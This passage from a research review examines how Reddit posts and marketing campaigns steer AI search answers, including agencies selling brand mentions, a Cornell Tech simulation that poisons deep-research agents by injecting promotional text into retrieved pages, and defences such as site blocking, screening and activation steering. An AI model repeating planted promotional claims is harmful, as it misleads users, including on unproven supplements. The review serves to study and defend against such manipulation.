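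However, none of the experiments placed a claimed credential inside a forum post. Mammen and colleagues' prompts described the expert in the third person, as if somebody had already confirmed their rank. AI search would receive a forum post as part of a retrieved page, not as a message from its user, so the small effect of users' own claims in GPT-5.4 does not show that boasting on a forum is useless. In Kumar and Chopra's tests of four open models, false endorsements also misled the models when placed in text laid out as a retrieved document.

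Calling an answer "verified" may be more effective than claiming a degree. Sites already use similar language; Stack Overflow, for example, describes its content as "human-validated". An asker's acceptance mark could have a comparable effect, but this is a guess because none of these studies tested one.

The evidence on followers is weaker because AI search may never show the model how many followers an author has. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search tool, by asking it 10,000 questions three times each. They compared the comments it selected with others in the same threads. Authors' karma had no significant overall link with selection, but a comment's score was the strongest predictor they found. The typical selected comment had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its thread, while the typical unselected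 one was near the middle. Well-known contributors may still benefit because they tend to attract more votes.

The audit is observational, so it doesn't prove that Reddit Answers relies on scores. A good answer may both attract votes and suit the search tool. Selected comments were also more formal and contained less personal experience, so someone who opens with a long account of their career to establish their credentials might make the tool less likely to use their comment.

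Contributors could benefit most clearly from repeating a claim, since one extra copy was enough to reverse the models' ranking of sources. Some already repeat themselves, for example by pasting the same Java security code under different questions. But this would help them in AI search only if the system fetched at least two of the copies for the same query.

### Why AI search can still rely on Reddit

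Even if models rank social media users below governments and newspapers, some AI search services often cite Reddit because a search system chooses pages before the model compares them. When Schuster and colleagues compared governments with social media users as sources, every prompt contained a government table. A search for which running shoes last longest may return no government page, so the model can't favour one.

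Even when official pages are available, a model may cite forum pages more often because there are more of them. Suppose a search returns eight Reddit threads and two official pages, and the model is half as likely to cite any given thread as an official page. Reddit would still supply 8 × 0.5 = 4 citations for every 2 from the official pages, or two-thirds of the total. Citation counts therefore can't show how much weight a model gives Reddit without a record of which pages the model could choose from.

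In the audit of Reddit Answers, the tool's answers depended heavily on which threads it fetched. When it fetched the same threads for a repeated question from one of the larger communities, it wrote nearly the same answer 89.6% of the time. When it fetched different threads, it wrote nearly the same answer in only one of 8,657 comparisons. Votes seem to affect retrieval too, because the tool was more likely to find the original post behind a question if that post had a high score.

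Services also differ in which pages they choose. Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of the same questions to GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 with web search available, and only 0.4% of the models' citations were to Reddit, far fewer than to health and tax authorities. The questions covered subjects such as health, money and law, on which official advice is plentiful, so the result may not apply to shopping.

Source names can still strongly affect which results a model chooses after it has retrieved them. For *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, then compared results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. In a separate test, the team swapped the site names on two items without changing the descriptions. A favoured name made models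 19 to 65 points more likely to choose a shopping item, depending on the model.

The preference could also outweigh the user's needs. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the poorer item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, a typical model chose the poorer item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, the figure was 2%. These searches were much more realistic than a pair of invented tables, but they involved shops, travel sites and academic publishers, so they don't show how models would treat a forum.

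### Where the preferences come from

Models might learn source preferences from ordinary web text, in which people treat official records as more reliable than strangers' posts. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences tended to rank sources similarly, possibly because developers train on much of the same web text. They also found that two models built from the same version of Llama but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences. Later training can therefore change which sources a model favours, even if the original preference came from the web.

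Song and colleagues created a new preference in three models, which learned to use a shop's name as a shortcut for judging its product. They invented pairs of shop names and trained the models on 5,000 comparisons in which the better product was always the right choice. When one shop's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of comparisons between equally good products. When its name appeared on the better product only 20% of the time, they chose it in 25% to 29%, and when the split was even, they chose it close to 50% of the time.

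This shows that preference training can create a source preference, but not that it created the ones in existing chatbots. None of these studies changed the web text that a model first learned from, so they don't measure how much forum posts contributed.

The forum votes described earlier probably don't teach a preference between sites in this way. Both replies in a preference pair came from the same site, so the site's name couldn't help a model predict the winner. But the professions that authors state can differ within a pair. If voters usually prefer the reply that begins "I'm a lawyer", a model could learn to favour those words even when the legal advice that follows is wrong.

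## Promotional posts on Reddit and their effect on AI search

In late May 2026 the volunteer moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped allowing new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some, such as insulin, are well-studied medicines, but members also discuss compounds that researchers have tested only in animals. According to the moderators, companies that sell these products were using the forum to influence answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Marketers call this answer-engine optimisation, which means publishing text so that AI search will repeat or cite it.

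### What the moderators of r/biohackers saw

The ban was a response to these companies' marketing and to other problems on the forum. In their announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators also complained about a surge of interest in peptides and heavy use of AI.

One moderator thought that ordinary product plugs had always existed and could be acceptable, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). The campaigns that worried the moderators were harder to recognise. Somebody would post a broad question that almost every member had an opinion on, and once the thread was busy, other accounts would mention a brand in the replies. The moderator believed that agencies had planned these threads from the start.

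The same forum's moderator gave an example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A member had asked for advice about high cholesterol and attached screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After people replied, the member added a link to the app, saying that others kept asking about it. The moderator deleted the thread after concluding that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments.

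That conclusion is plausible, but a satisfied customer could have posted the same link. Moderators can't see who pays an account's owner. One of them described the work as mostly "pattern recognition" and worried about punishing innocent people. The public evidence is mostly the moderators' own judgement. The OECD's incident database also lists the case, but its entry, *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), is an AI-written summary of press coverage and adds no independent evidence.

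The moderators still allow discussion of peptides in weekly threads, and the older posts remain. Limiting discussion to these threads may also affect what AI search finds from honest members. Someone who had a bad reaction to a compound can no longer write a post about it with the compound's name in the title, and one comment in a long thread on many subjects may be harder for a search system to retrieve.

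### Agencies that sell mentions

Shanzila Ahmed's start-up, ReachLLM, writes Reddit posts to get its clients into chatbots' answers. In a Bloomberg report published by The Star, *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), Ahmed said that ChatGPT had cited some of the posts within a day, and that Reddit had since removed some of those it cited. The firm responds by continuing to post, so that chatbots always have something new to cite.

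Ahmed also said that some clients in niche industries had benefited from creating and moderating their own subreddits, as Reddit calls its forums. Moderators are normally volunteers who don't work for the seller, but in these subreddits the company's own staff can decide which comments about its product stay up.

Another agency charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions of a brand, according to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. If the lowest price buys 35 mentions, each costs about $71. A seller who earns $30 per sale, as in the earlier example, would cover that cost with three sales, even if the post earned no karma. Moderators of a forum for software businesses banned promotional posts in June 2026 after a flood of such campaigns.

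Agencies may exaggerate their results to attract clients, so these accounts are better evidence of intent than of success. Nor do they show how much of Reddit's advertising is aimed at AI. In 2024, 404 Media reported on a tool called Reply Guy that searched Reddit for relevant discussions and automatically posted replies promoting its users' companies. A post that promotes a product to human readers may look identical to one written for a chatbot.

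The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* describes promotion on forums about skincare, weight loss and music, where the same uncertainty arises. On r/SkincareAddiction, which has more than a million weekly visitors, one account answered a question about a facial spray by recommending a rival brand and citing its credentials. The account had praised that brand's spray in several other threads, including some about unrelated products. A member noticed, and the moderators set a filter to hold future posts about the brand for review, but nobody established who ran the account.

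Moderators once looked for links with tracking codes to identify promotional posts, but some search marketers now think that mentioning a brand without a link is enough to influence AI search. Such mentions leave less evidence of a commercial motive, so moderators of r/loseit, a weight-loss forum, look for other signs, such as posts that always give a product's exact name and never criticise it.

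On r/indieheads, a music forum, moderators found four accounts within a week that they believed belonged to record labels. It was unclear whether the labels cared about AI search. The moderators set up a system that lets labels take part under their own names, and dozens have joined. Disclosure helps human readers judge a recommendation, but it helps AI search only if the system retrieves the disclosure along with the comment and uses it.

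### What Reddit removes

Reddit announced on July 6, 2026 that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter. Its users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, by a Reddit employee who posts as ailewu. That is about 12 million a day, so the spam Reddit caught would be roughly 0.2% of everything posted.

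This figure covers all kinds of spam, not just posts meant to influence chatbots, and excludes any spam Reddit missed. About 2,800 items a day get through if the systems catch 90% of spam, and 225,000 if they catch 10%. Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools rather than a large increase in spam.

Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. The Star says the fall was from the first quarter of the previous year, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* says it was from the previous three months. Reddit can count only the spam it eventually recognises. It also has a commercial reason to show that the problem is under control, since it earned $762 million from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to EMARKETER.

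Removing fake votes may matter as much as removing posts. Engadget reports that Reddit cancels close to 2 million inauthentic votes a day. In the audit of Reddit Answers, a comment's score was the strongest predictor of whether the tool selected it, so a seller whose fake votes were not cancelled might gain more than one who posted more often.

A 2025 experiment gives a rough idea of how many fake accounts survive. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum. They said that within two weeks, other users could no longer see posts from 21 of their first 34 accounts. The other 13 stayed active, and the forum's moderators counted about 1,700 comments in all. The survival rate for marketers today could be quite different, because those accounts argued about opinions instead of promoting products and Reddit has since changed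 its detection.

Volunteer community moderators still made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments on Reddit in the second half of 2025, according to The Star, though they remove posts for many reasons besides advertising. Google changed its spam policies in May 2026 to cover its AI search features explicitly, PPC Land reports. Neither fact shows how long a typical promotional post stays available to AI search.

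### How often AI search cites Reddit

The incentive to advertise on Reddit depends partly on how often AI search uses it. Axios reported that in 2025 the search analytics company Ahrefs found Reddit in 5.5% of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, more than any other source. The marketing company Semrush ran 325,000 prompts in January and February 2026 and found Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT search, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit Is the Top Cited Domain Across ChatGPT Search, Google AI Mode* (2026). The Verge obtained Semrush figures that put Reddit first again in May.

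These figures aren't all directly comparable, because some are shares of answers and others are shares of citations. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers with ten citations each, and 38 of the 1,000 citations, or 3.8%, are to Reddit. If each of the 38 is in a different answer, 38% of the answers cite Reddit. If there are about six per answer, only six or seven answers cite Reddit, but it supplies most of their citations.

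The choice of questions also affects the results. Semrush worked with LinkedIn on its analysis and included professional topics suited to that site, while other firms track questions that interest their clients. No public count uses a random sample of the questions people ask.

Most of the counts come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Promptwatch, whose figures appear widely in the press, advertises a service that shows brands which Reddit threads AI systems cite and where to post. Its numbers may still be accurate, and the company has been open about their limits. But citation counts include both honest posts and advertisements, so even an accurate count doesn't measure how much promotional text reaches users.

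### The fall in August 2026

Reddit's share of ChatGPT search's citations fell from an average of 3.83% between July 18 and August 7, 2026, to 0.52% between August 14 and 17, according to the Promptwatch data in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*. An agency that sold Reddit mentions in July could have lost most of its audience on ChatGPT by mid-August, though the posts would still have reached Reddit's own readers.

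Another firm that tracks AI citations found a similar fall using different questions. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations in three industries dropped from 1.94% on August 9 to 0.21% on August 16. The number of Reddit citations fell from 1,408 to 270, but ChatGPT also gave many more citations overall in the later week, which exaggerates the drop in share. Had the total stayed the same, Reddit's share would still have fallen to about 0.37%.

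Brandlight concludes that the change was confined to ChatGPT, but its Google figures count citations to all sites, so they can't show whether Reddit's share held steady there. Promptwatch found that over the same period as the ChatGPT drop, Reddit citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, which are much smaller falls than ChatGPT's but not negligible.

The cause of the drop in Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations is unknown. On August 8, the share of ChatGPT's background searches restricted to particular websites rose from 0.37% to 16.8% in a single day. Reddit's share of citations also fell that day, but the larger drop came six days later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained*. In *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, the software developer Willison (2026) looked for an instruction telling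 ChatGPT to avoid Reddit and couldn't find one.

Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection could explain part of the drop. Brandlight's result makes that less likely, but both firms rely on automated tracking, so a change in how ChatGPT responds to it could affect both results.

Reddit's share had also collapsed in September 2025 and later recovered. One analyst suggested that Google had made it harder for data suppliers to collect results beyond the first few pages, where many Reddit threads appear. If so, Google's change altered how often another company's chatbot cited Reddit, without anyone judging whether the posts were reliable.

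ChatGPT didn't stop using Reddit altogether in August. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer in which six of the eight citations came from one subreddit. ChatGPT had searched that forum for posts up to 3,650 days (about ten years) old. A single answer can't show how common this is, but it helps explain why the rules of r/FoodNYC, a restaurant forum, specifically mention brands that comment on old posts. AI search can still find an old thread, even though few people may be watching it.

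Access to Reddit may change again. In *Reddit Is Going Logged-In Only*, Csutoras (November 2026) said that Reddit still influenced purchases through search and AI, but advised brands to watch how its login tests affected access. Reddit has also considered ending the licence that lets Google train its Gemini models on Reddit posts, according to EMARKETER.

### A simulation with invented products

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) directly tested whether a planted comment can change an AI system's advice. They studied deep-research agents, which run many web searches for one question and combine the results into a report with citations.

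The team at Cornell Tech gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. The topics included restaurants, antivirus software, dating apps and canceling subscriptions. All three systems searched Google and used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, to write their reports.

Without any interference, 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, meaning text that the public can add without an editor's approval. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages. The same pages often came up for different questions on a topic. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products.

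The researchers then placed a program between the systems and their search results. When a system retrieved a chosen page, the program added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract from the search engine. The researchers didn't post this text on Reddit. Because the names were invented, a system could only have gotten them from the added text.

| Share of runs with one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
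|---|---|---|---|
| System retrieved the page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The chance of a report naming the product is

P(named) = P(retrieved) × P(named, if retrieved).

Co-STORM retrieved the page in 60.6% of runs and named the product in 50.6% of those, or about 31% of all runs. After retrieving the page, STORM named the product 48.6% of the time and OmniThink 37.8%. The abstract describes this range, 38% to 51%, as the share of reports that cited the text, but the detailed results show that it is the share of runs that named the product, counting only runs in which the system retrieved the page. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%.

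An AI search system can also cite a page without repeating the advertisement in it. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved the page, but named the product in only about half of those reports. A marketing firm that counts citations to its client's Reddit threads would therefore overestimate how often readers saw the client's name.

The retrieval rates apply to pages that these systems already used often for the topic, so an ordinary Reddit comment would usually be far less likely to reach a report. The added words also made up about a third of the extract they appeared in, so they were more prominent than a comment would be in a long discussion.

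Results varied between topics. Once a system had retrieved the page, it named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model treated claims about an unknown cryptocurrency as less reliable. Each topic had only 16 questions on average, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

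### Full threads and supplement questions

The team repeated the test with full Reddit threads from an archive to see whether a longer discussion would weaken the advertisement's effect. They added about 130 words of promotional text to the end of each of three threads per topic. This text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of the text the systems retrieved.

The study compares these results with the test that altered one extract, and finds little difference for Co-STORM. A closer comparison is with a version of the extract test that also altered three pages:

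| With three altered pages | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the product, short extracts | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Named the product, full threads | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |
| Named it if retrieved, short extracts | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Named it if retrieved, full threads | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |

When a system had retrieved the advertisement, surrounding it with a full discussion reduced its effect by 9 to 12 percentage points, even though the advertisement itself was ten times as long. The overall reduction was larger, partly because all three systems received the altered text in fewer runs, but a passage at the bottom of a thread still reached about a fifth to a third of all reports. The simulation left out replies that real readers might have posted saying they had never heard of the product.

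The original 11 topics included weight-loss and muscle-building supplements, but the systems almost never retrieved the altered pages for those questions. After moderators of supplement forums reported real campaigns, the researchers ran a separate test with 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts. They kept questions in which someone was deciding whether to take a compound and left out compounds supported by good evidence. They used only Co-STORM and the short extracts, and promoted a supplement that doesn't exist.

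Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 99 questions (21.5%), cited it for 97 and named the invented supplement in 46 reports (10%). The study describes this as recommending the supplement, but the test counted every report that contained the name, which would include any that called it a poor choice. The questions were also ones on which official advice is scarce, so the 10% would probably be lower for common medicines. Because the questions came from Reddit, Reddit pages may have been more likely to turn up.

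A made-up compound appeared in one report in ten after the researchers added a single short passage to what the system read. A person who asks such a question may be deciding whether to inject something.

### Gemini and OpenAI

The team couldn't run the test on commercial systems without posting advertisements on the real web, which they considered unethical. Instead, they asked two commercial systems the original 176 questions and counted the sources each system cited. Google's Gemini Deep Research gave 5,157 citations, including 623 (12.1%) to user-generated content. OpenAI's Deep Research gave 748 citations, including 3 (0.4%) to user-generated content.

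Gemini cited between three and four such pages per question, and OpenAI's system cited one for about every 59 questions. The gap suggests that a seller's chances depend heavily on which company's product a customer uses. But the counts cover only cited pages, so OpenAI's low figure doesn't prove that its system ignored forums. A system may read a Reddit thread, take a product's name from it and cite the product maker's website instead.

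The results can't be carried over to either company's current systems. The versions tested date from 2025, and OpenAI's research tool is separate from ChatGPT search, which was citing Reddit far more often in July 2026. Newer models may also handle retrieved text differently. In Kumar and Chopra's tests, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never changed a correct answer because of a false note from a "verified source". But a restaurant recommendation has no comparable correct answer for a model to keep.

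One of the researchers told 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment almost the same as a government website. The simulation doesn't test that claim, since it never gave a system the same recommendation from both. Schuster and colleagues made such comparisons, and most of the models they tested favored government sources, though sometimes only slightly.

### The missing measurement

The reports from moderators and agencies establish that people are trying to influence AI search, but they contain no measurement of the effect. The simulation measures an effect, but on text that no moderator could delete, in systems that few members of the public use. A full estimate needs one more term:

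P(named) = P(still online) × P(retrieved) × P(named, if retrieved).

If a promotional comment had a 20% chance of surviving until a search system collected it, its chance of getting the product into a report would fall from about 31% to 6% on a page like the one in the Co-STORM test. With the same chance of survival on an obscure page that had a 2% chance of retrieval, the comment would get the product into a report 0.2% of the time.

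Low odds may not discourage an agency that posts in bulk. If it posts 35 such comments, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one works for a given question is about 7%. Removing posts faster lowers the odds, but the agency can compensate by posting more, which is roughly what Ahmed described. Moderators then have more posts to check, and honest members face more suspicion. One moderator of r/SkincareAddiction admitted becoming warier of small brands in general.

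The r/biohackers ban offers a way to measure what the simulation left out. Researchers with saved AI answers from before and after late May 2026 could check whether mentions of particular peptide brands fell relative to mentions of supplement brands that the ban didn't cover. They would need answers from the same version of each system, because a change like ChatGPT's in August could easily hide the ban's effect. Old threads would also delay any change.

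### Fetched text and learned text

The simulation did not involve training a model. The invented restaurant or supplement appeared only in reports for which the system had retrieved the added words. The experiment therefore shows that a Reddit comment can change what AI search repeats from a page, but it does not show any effect on what a model has learned about restaurants or medicine.

Deleting a planted comment eventually removes it from AI search, but not from copies that developers have already made. Such copies are more likely to exist because Reddit has licensing deals with OpenAI and Google and because some of the threads are old.

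A single comment can dominate one search result, but it is a tiny part of a model's training data. To teach a model a brand's name, a seller would probably need many posts that got past both Reddit's removals and the developer's filters. The agencies that sell dozens of mentions a month could conceivably produce that many, but neither they nor the moderators have shown that this has happened.

Researchers could look for such an effect by asking models about heavily promoted products with web search switched off. A model that still favoured one of them might have picked up that preference from Reddit, or equally from the company's website, press coverage or satisfied customers. The Cornell results were easy to interpret because they involved an invented name, but using one here would mean advertising a nonexistent product to real people.

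## Experiments with source weighting and filtering

Developers can change how much a forum post influences a model when they choose training text, teach the model to handle conflicting claims, or set how an AI search system picks pages. Researchers have tested methods for all three. Most of these methods raise or lower the influence of a whole site or type of page, and few of the tests check whether the model's answers became more accurate.

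### Sorting web pages by topic and format

Large web crawls come with no summary of their contents. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which gives each page one of 24 topics, such as health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial. They had Llama models label about a million example pages, trained a much smaller program to imitate those labels, and ran it on 200 billion tokens of web text.

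To decide how much of each format to use, the team trained 512 very small models on different random mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts a model's test performance from its mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. They did the same for topics. They capped each category at 6.5 times its original share.

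The table compares the result with the original text and with the pages the DataComp-LM filter would keep. That filter was trained partly on top-scored Reddit answers.

| Format | Original web text | Mixture for both tests | DataComp-LM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
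| Tutorials | 3.6% | 20.3% | 5.1% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.9% | 4.9% |

The mixture gave question-and-answer forums 3.5 times their original weight, mostly because of MMLU. The best mixture for MMLU alone gave them 2.4%, while the best one for HellaSwag alone cut them to 0.5%. The comment section category, which includes discussion forums, lost a quarter of its share. A Stack Overflow page would therefore probably gain weight, while many Reddit threads would lose it. The mixture dropped nearly all user reviews.

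The team then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. Average accuracy on nine tests was 51.6% with the original proportions, 53.4% with the new format proportions, 53.7% with the new topic proportions and 54.6% with both. Applying the new proportions to data selected by the DataComp-LM filter also raised accuracy, from 55.1% to 56.1%. Forums may not have contributed to these gains, because the mixture changed the share of every format at once, and the shares of tutorials and academic writing grew far more than that of forums.

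Wettig and colleagues kept the DataComp-LM filter's proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category. A model trained on these pages kept only 35% of the filter's gain in average accuracy. The filter therefore seems to help mainly by choosing particular pages, and less by favouring formats such as forums.

WebOrganizer doesn't distinguish between pages in the same category, and the team acknowledges that its categories don't capture factual errors. The combined mixture gives health 7.1% of the text and question-and-answer forums 2.8%, so health questions on those forums get about 7.1% × 2.8% = 0.2%, whether doctors or supplement sellers wrote the answers.

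### Putting the address before the text

Metadata conditioning keeps the text as it is and adds a label that shows where it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, did this in the following way:

1. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document.
2. The model predicted the document as usual, but the training program ignored its predictions of the address.
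3. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

A page's web address helps the model predict what kind of text will follow. A joke about Apple's chief executive is easier to predict after the address of a humour site than after Wikipedia's. The last stage of training had to leave addresses out, because a model that saw them throughout scored 14 points lower than an ordinary model on a science test.

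A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion, so it needed a third less data. The team also replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that the labels help mainly by showing which documents share a source. The reputation attached to a site's name seems to matter much less.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger saving with full page addresses. Their model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the average score after 100 billion tokens was 46.9% with addresses and 46.7% without. Labels giving a page's WebOrganizer categories or a rough score for its educational quality brought no saving. The team also couldn't reproduce the gain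 from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because the data and the testing program were different.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then tried a finer quality scale, on which a page might score 37 instead of 4. These scores saved about as much training as web addresses did, but using both together brought no further gain in the end. The scores came from a program trained to imitate Llama 3's ratings of how educational a page is, so a clear lesson containing a false fact could still score highly.

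Nearly all of these results concern how much text a model needs to reach a given score on general tests. The exception is one of the ten tests Gao and colleagues used, TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The score was 35.2% with ordinary training and 38.5% with web addresses added, but an ordinary model trained on 80 billion more tokens reached 37.8%. The team trained each model once and asked at most 1,000 questions per test, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points between two such scores. These results are therefore too weak to show that labelling sources makes a model more truthful.

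Addresses can also steer a model after training. Without worked examples, the model from the same study answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly when given no address, 60.9% when given the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when given that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses could help too. A developer could use this to ask for answers in the manner of a careful site, although those answers could still be wrong.

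### Learning to rely on a trusted label

The earlier *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether a model can learn to believe one source more than another. The researchers gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on statements identifying them. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, one marking statements that agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text and the other marking statements that contradicted them. For example, a statement might identify "xyz" as Cleopatra, and a separate question and answer would confirm that xyz had been a queen.

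The team then trained the model on new statements, with no questions to confirm or contradict them. The model treated statements with the reliable string as true more often than those with the unreliable one. The strings had no meaning beforehand, so the model must have learned the difference during the first stage. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models. In a separate test, the model relied even more on statements that began with a string it had never seen, a result that remains unexplained.

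The gap between the two strings grew as they more accurately indicated whether a statement was true. A model should therefore learn less about what to believe from a label such as reddit.com, which covers both good and bad advice, than from the address of a carefully edited encyclopedia. However, when the strings were usually but not always right, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable string more than true statements with the unreliable one. A seller who gets a post onto a trusted site might benefit from the same effect.

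The 2025 experiments with web addresses measured general ability but did not test whether the models gave more weight to claims from some sites than from others. It is therefore unknown how strong this effect is in models trained on real websites.

### Making models harder to sway

Developers can also try to change how a model handles conflicting sources in the text it is given. The simplest way is to tell it to ignore an unreliable source, but *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that this often failed. Models received a reputable source and an unreliable one, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. When the unreliable source was Reddit, a separate grading model found Reddit's influence in 57% to 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

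Training can work better than instructions. Schuster and colleagues found that one extra copy of a claim could reverse a model's choice, and they reduced this effect in one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They recorded how the original model chose between two conflicting tables when each appeared once. They then trained a copy of the model to make the same choice when one table appeared twice, while keeping its ordinary choices close to the original's. They also added an instruction to consider the sources.

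The training examples came from newspapers and private individuals, and the test used governments and social media users. Before training, repeating a claim that had no source shifted the model's preference towards it by 45.9 points. Training cut this shift by 79.2%, to 9.55 points. As a side effect, the model's preference for a government table over one with no source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, retaining about 72.5% of its original strength.

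In comparisons between governments and social media users, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for governments rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The government's table therefore now beat a repeated post, but only by about 2 points.

The method may also make a model give too little weight to real agreement. After training, a claim posted separately by two users had an effect closer to that of a single copy with both users named above it. This helps against a seller with two accounts, but separate reports from ten customers that a product broke are good evidence. Schuster and colleagues tested the method only on tables they invented and don't know whether it works on realistic documents.

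Kumar and Chopra weakened the influence of a "verified source" by altering models as they ran. A model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average list for questions with a verified-source note to the average for the same questions without one. The difference gave them a direction *v*, which they scaled to length 1. They also removed any part of it that reflected the model's general manner as an assistant. They then replaced each list *h* with

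h − (h · v) v,

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *v*.

This reduced the share of trivia questions on which Qwen3.5 followed a false note from 42.7% to 5.2%. In GPT-OSS and two versions of OLMo, the share fell by 16 to 30 points, but those models still followed the note at least 44% of the time. The share hardly changed for Gemma 4. A direction based on users' claims of expertise reduced agreement with a false source much less.

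The team detected no loss of accuracy on 300 general exam questions and 200 mathematics problems per model, but with samples that small, they could have missed a loss of roughly 6 to 14 points. They also didn't test whether the altered models could still learn from a source that was right. The direction came from averaging the effects of true and false notes, so removing it may weaken the effects of both. If a model knows 60% of the answers and its sources are right 90% of the time, ignoring every source could lower its accuracy by 30 points.

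A newer method is meant to keep the useful effects of source labels. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) found that labels describing a source's reliability affected models' confidence and searching in appropriate ways, but also swayed their verdicts. Training on examples with swapped labels reduced the labels' effect on verdicts in a model with 4 billion parameters, without lowering its accuracy. Getting the same benefit in larger models remains an open problem.

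### Blocking and screening in AI search

Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell Tech team that added promotional text to search results, also tested defences against it. The simplest was to ignore sites where anyone can post. They blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM and ran all 176 of their original questions with and without the block. The block keeps planted text on those sites out of reports, along with everything else posted there. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so it used an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports contained 12.9 citations instead of 14.9.

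According to the paper's abstract, blocking these sites makes reports worse, but the measured loss was small. An AI grader scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The Cornell Tech team argues that these measures miss much of what forums contribute, because the grader's score mainly reflects how well the underlying model combines its material and the variety measure doesn't fully capture informal language or personal stories.

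That explanation is plausible, but it leaves little direct evidence that blocking does harm. A report on cancelling a subscription could read just as well without the one customer's tip that works, and the grader wouldn't know the tip was missing. To test for harm, people would have to follow the advice from both versions and compare the results. The harm probably varies by subject, since customers' experience matters more for judging a vacuum cleaner than for finding a tax deadline. A fixed list of blocked sites also leaves smaller forums open, and sellers could move to those.

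Screening each passage would preserve more honest advice. Using a language model to check every passage from user-generated sites would increase the three systems' model calls by 7% to 11%, while checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. The team gave no figure for how many planted passages such a check would catch, so its value is still unclear. They also considered a cheaper program trained for the task, but it would need labelled examples of planted and honest posts, which nobody has collected, and would sometimes discard honest posts that mention a brand.

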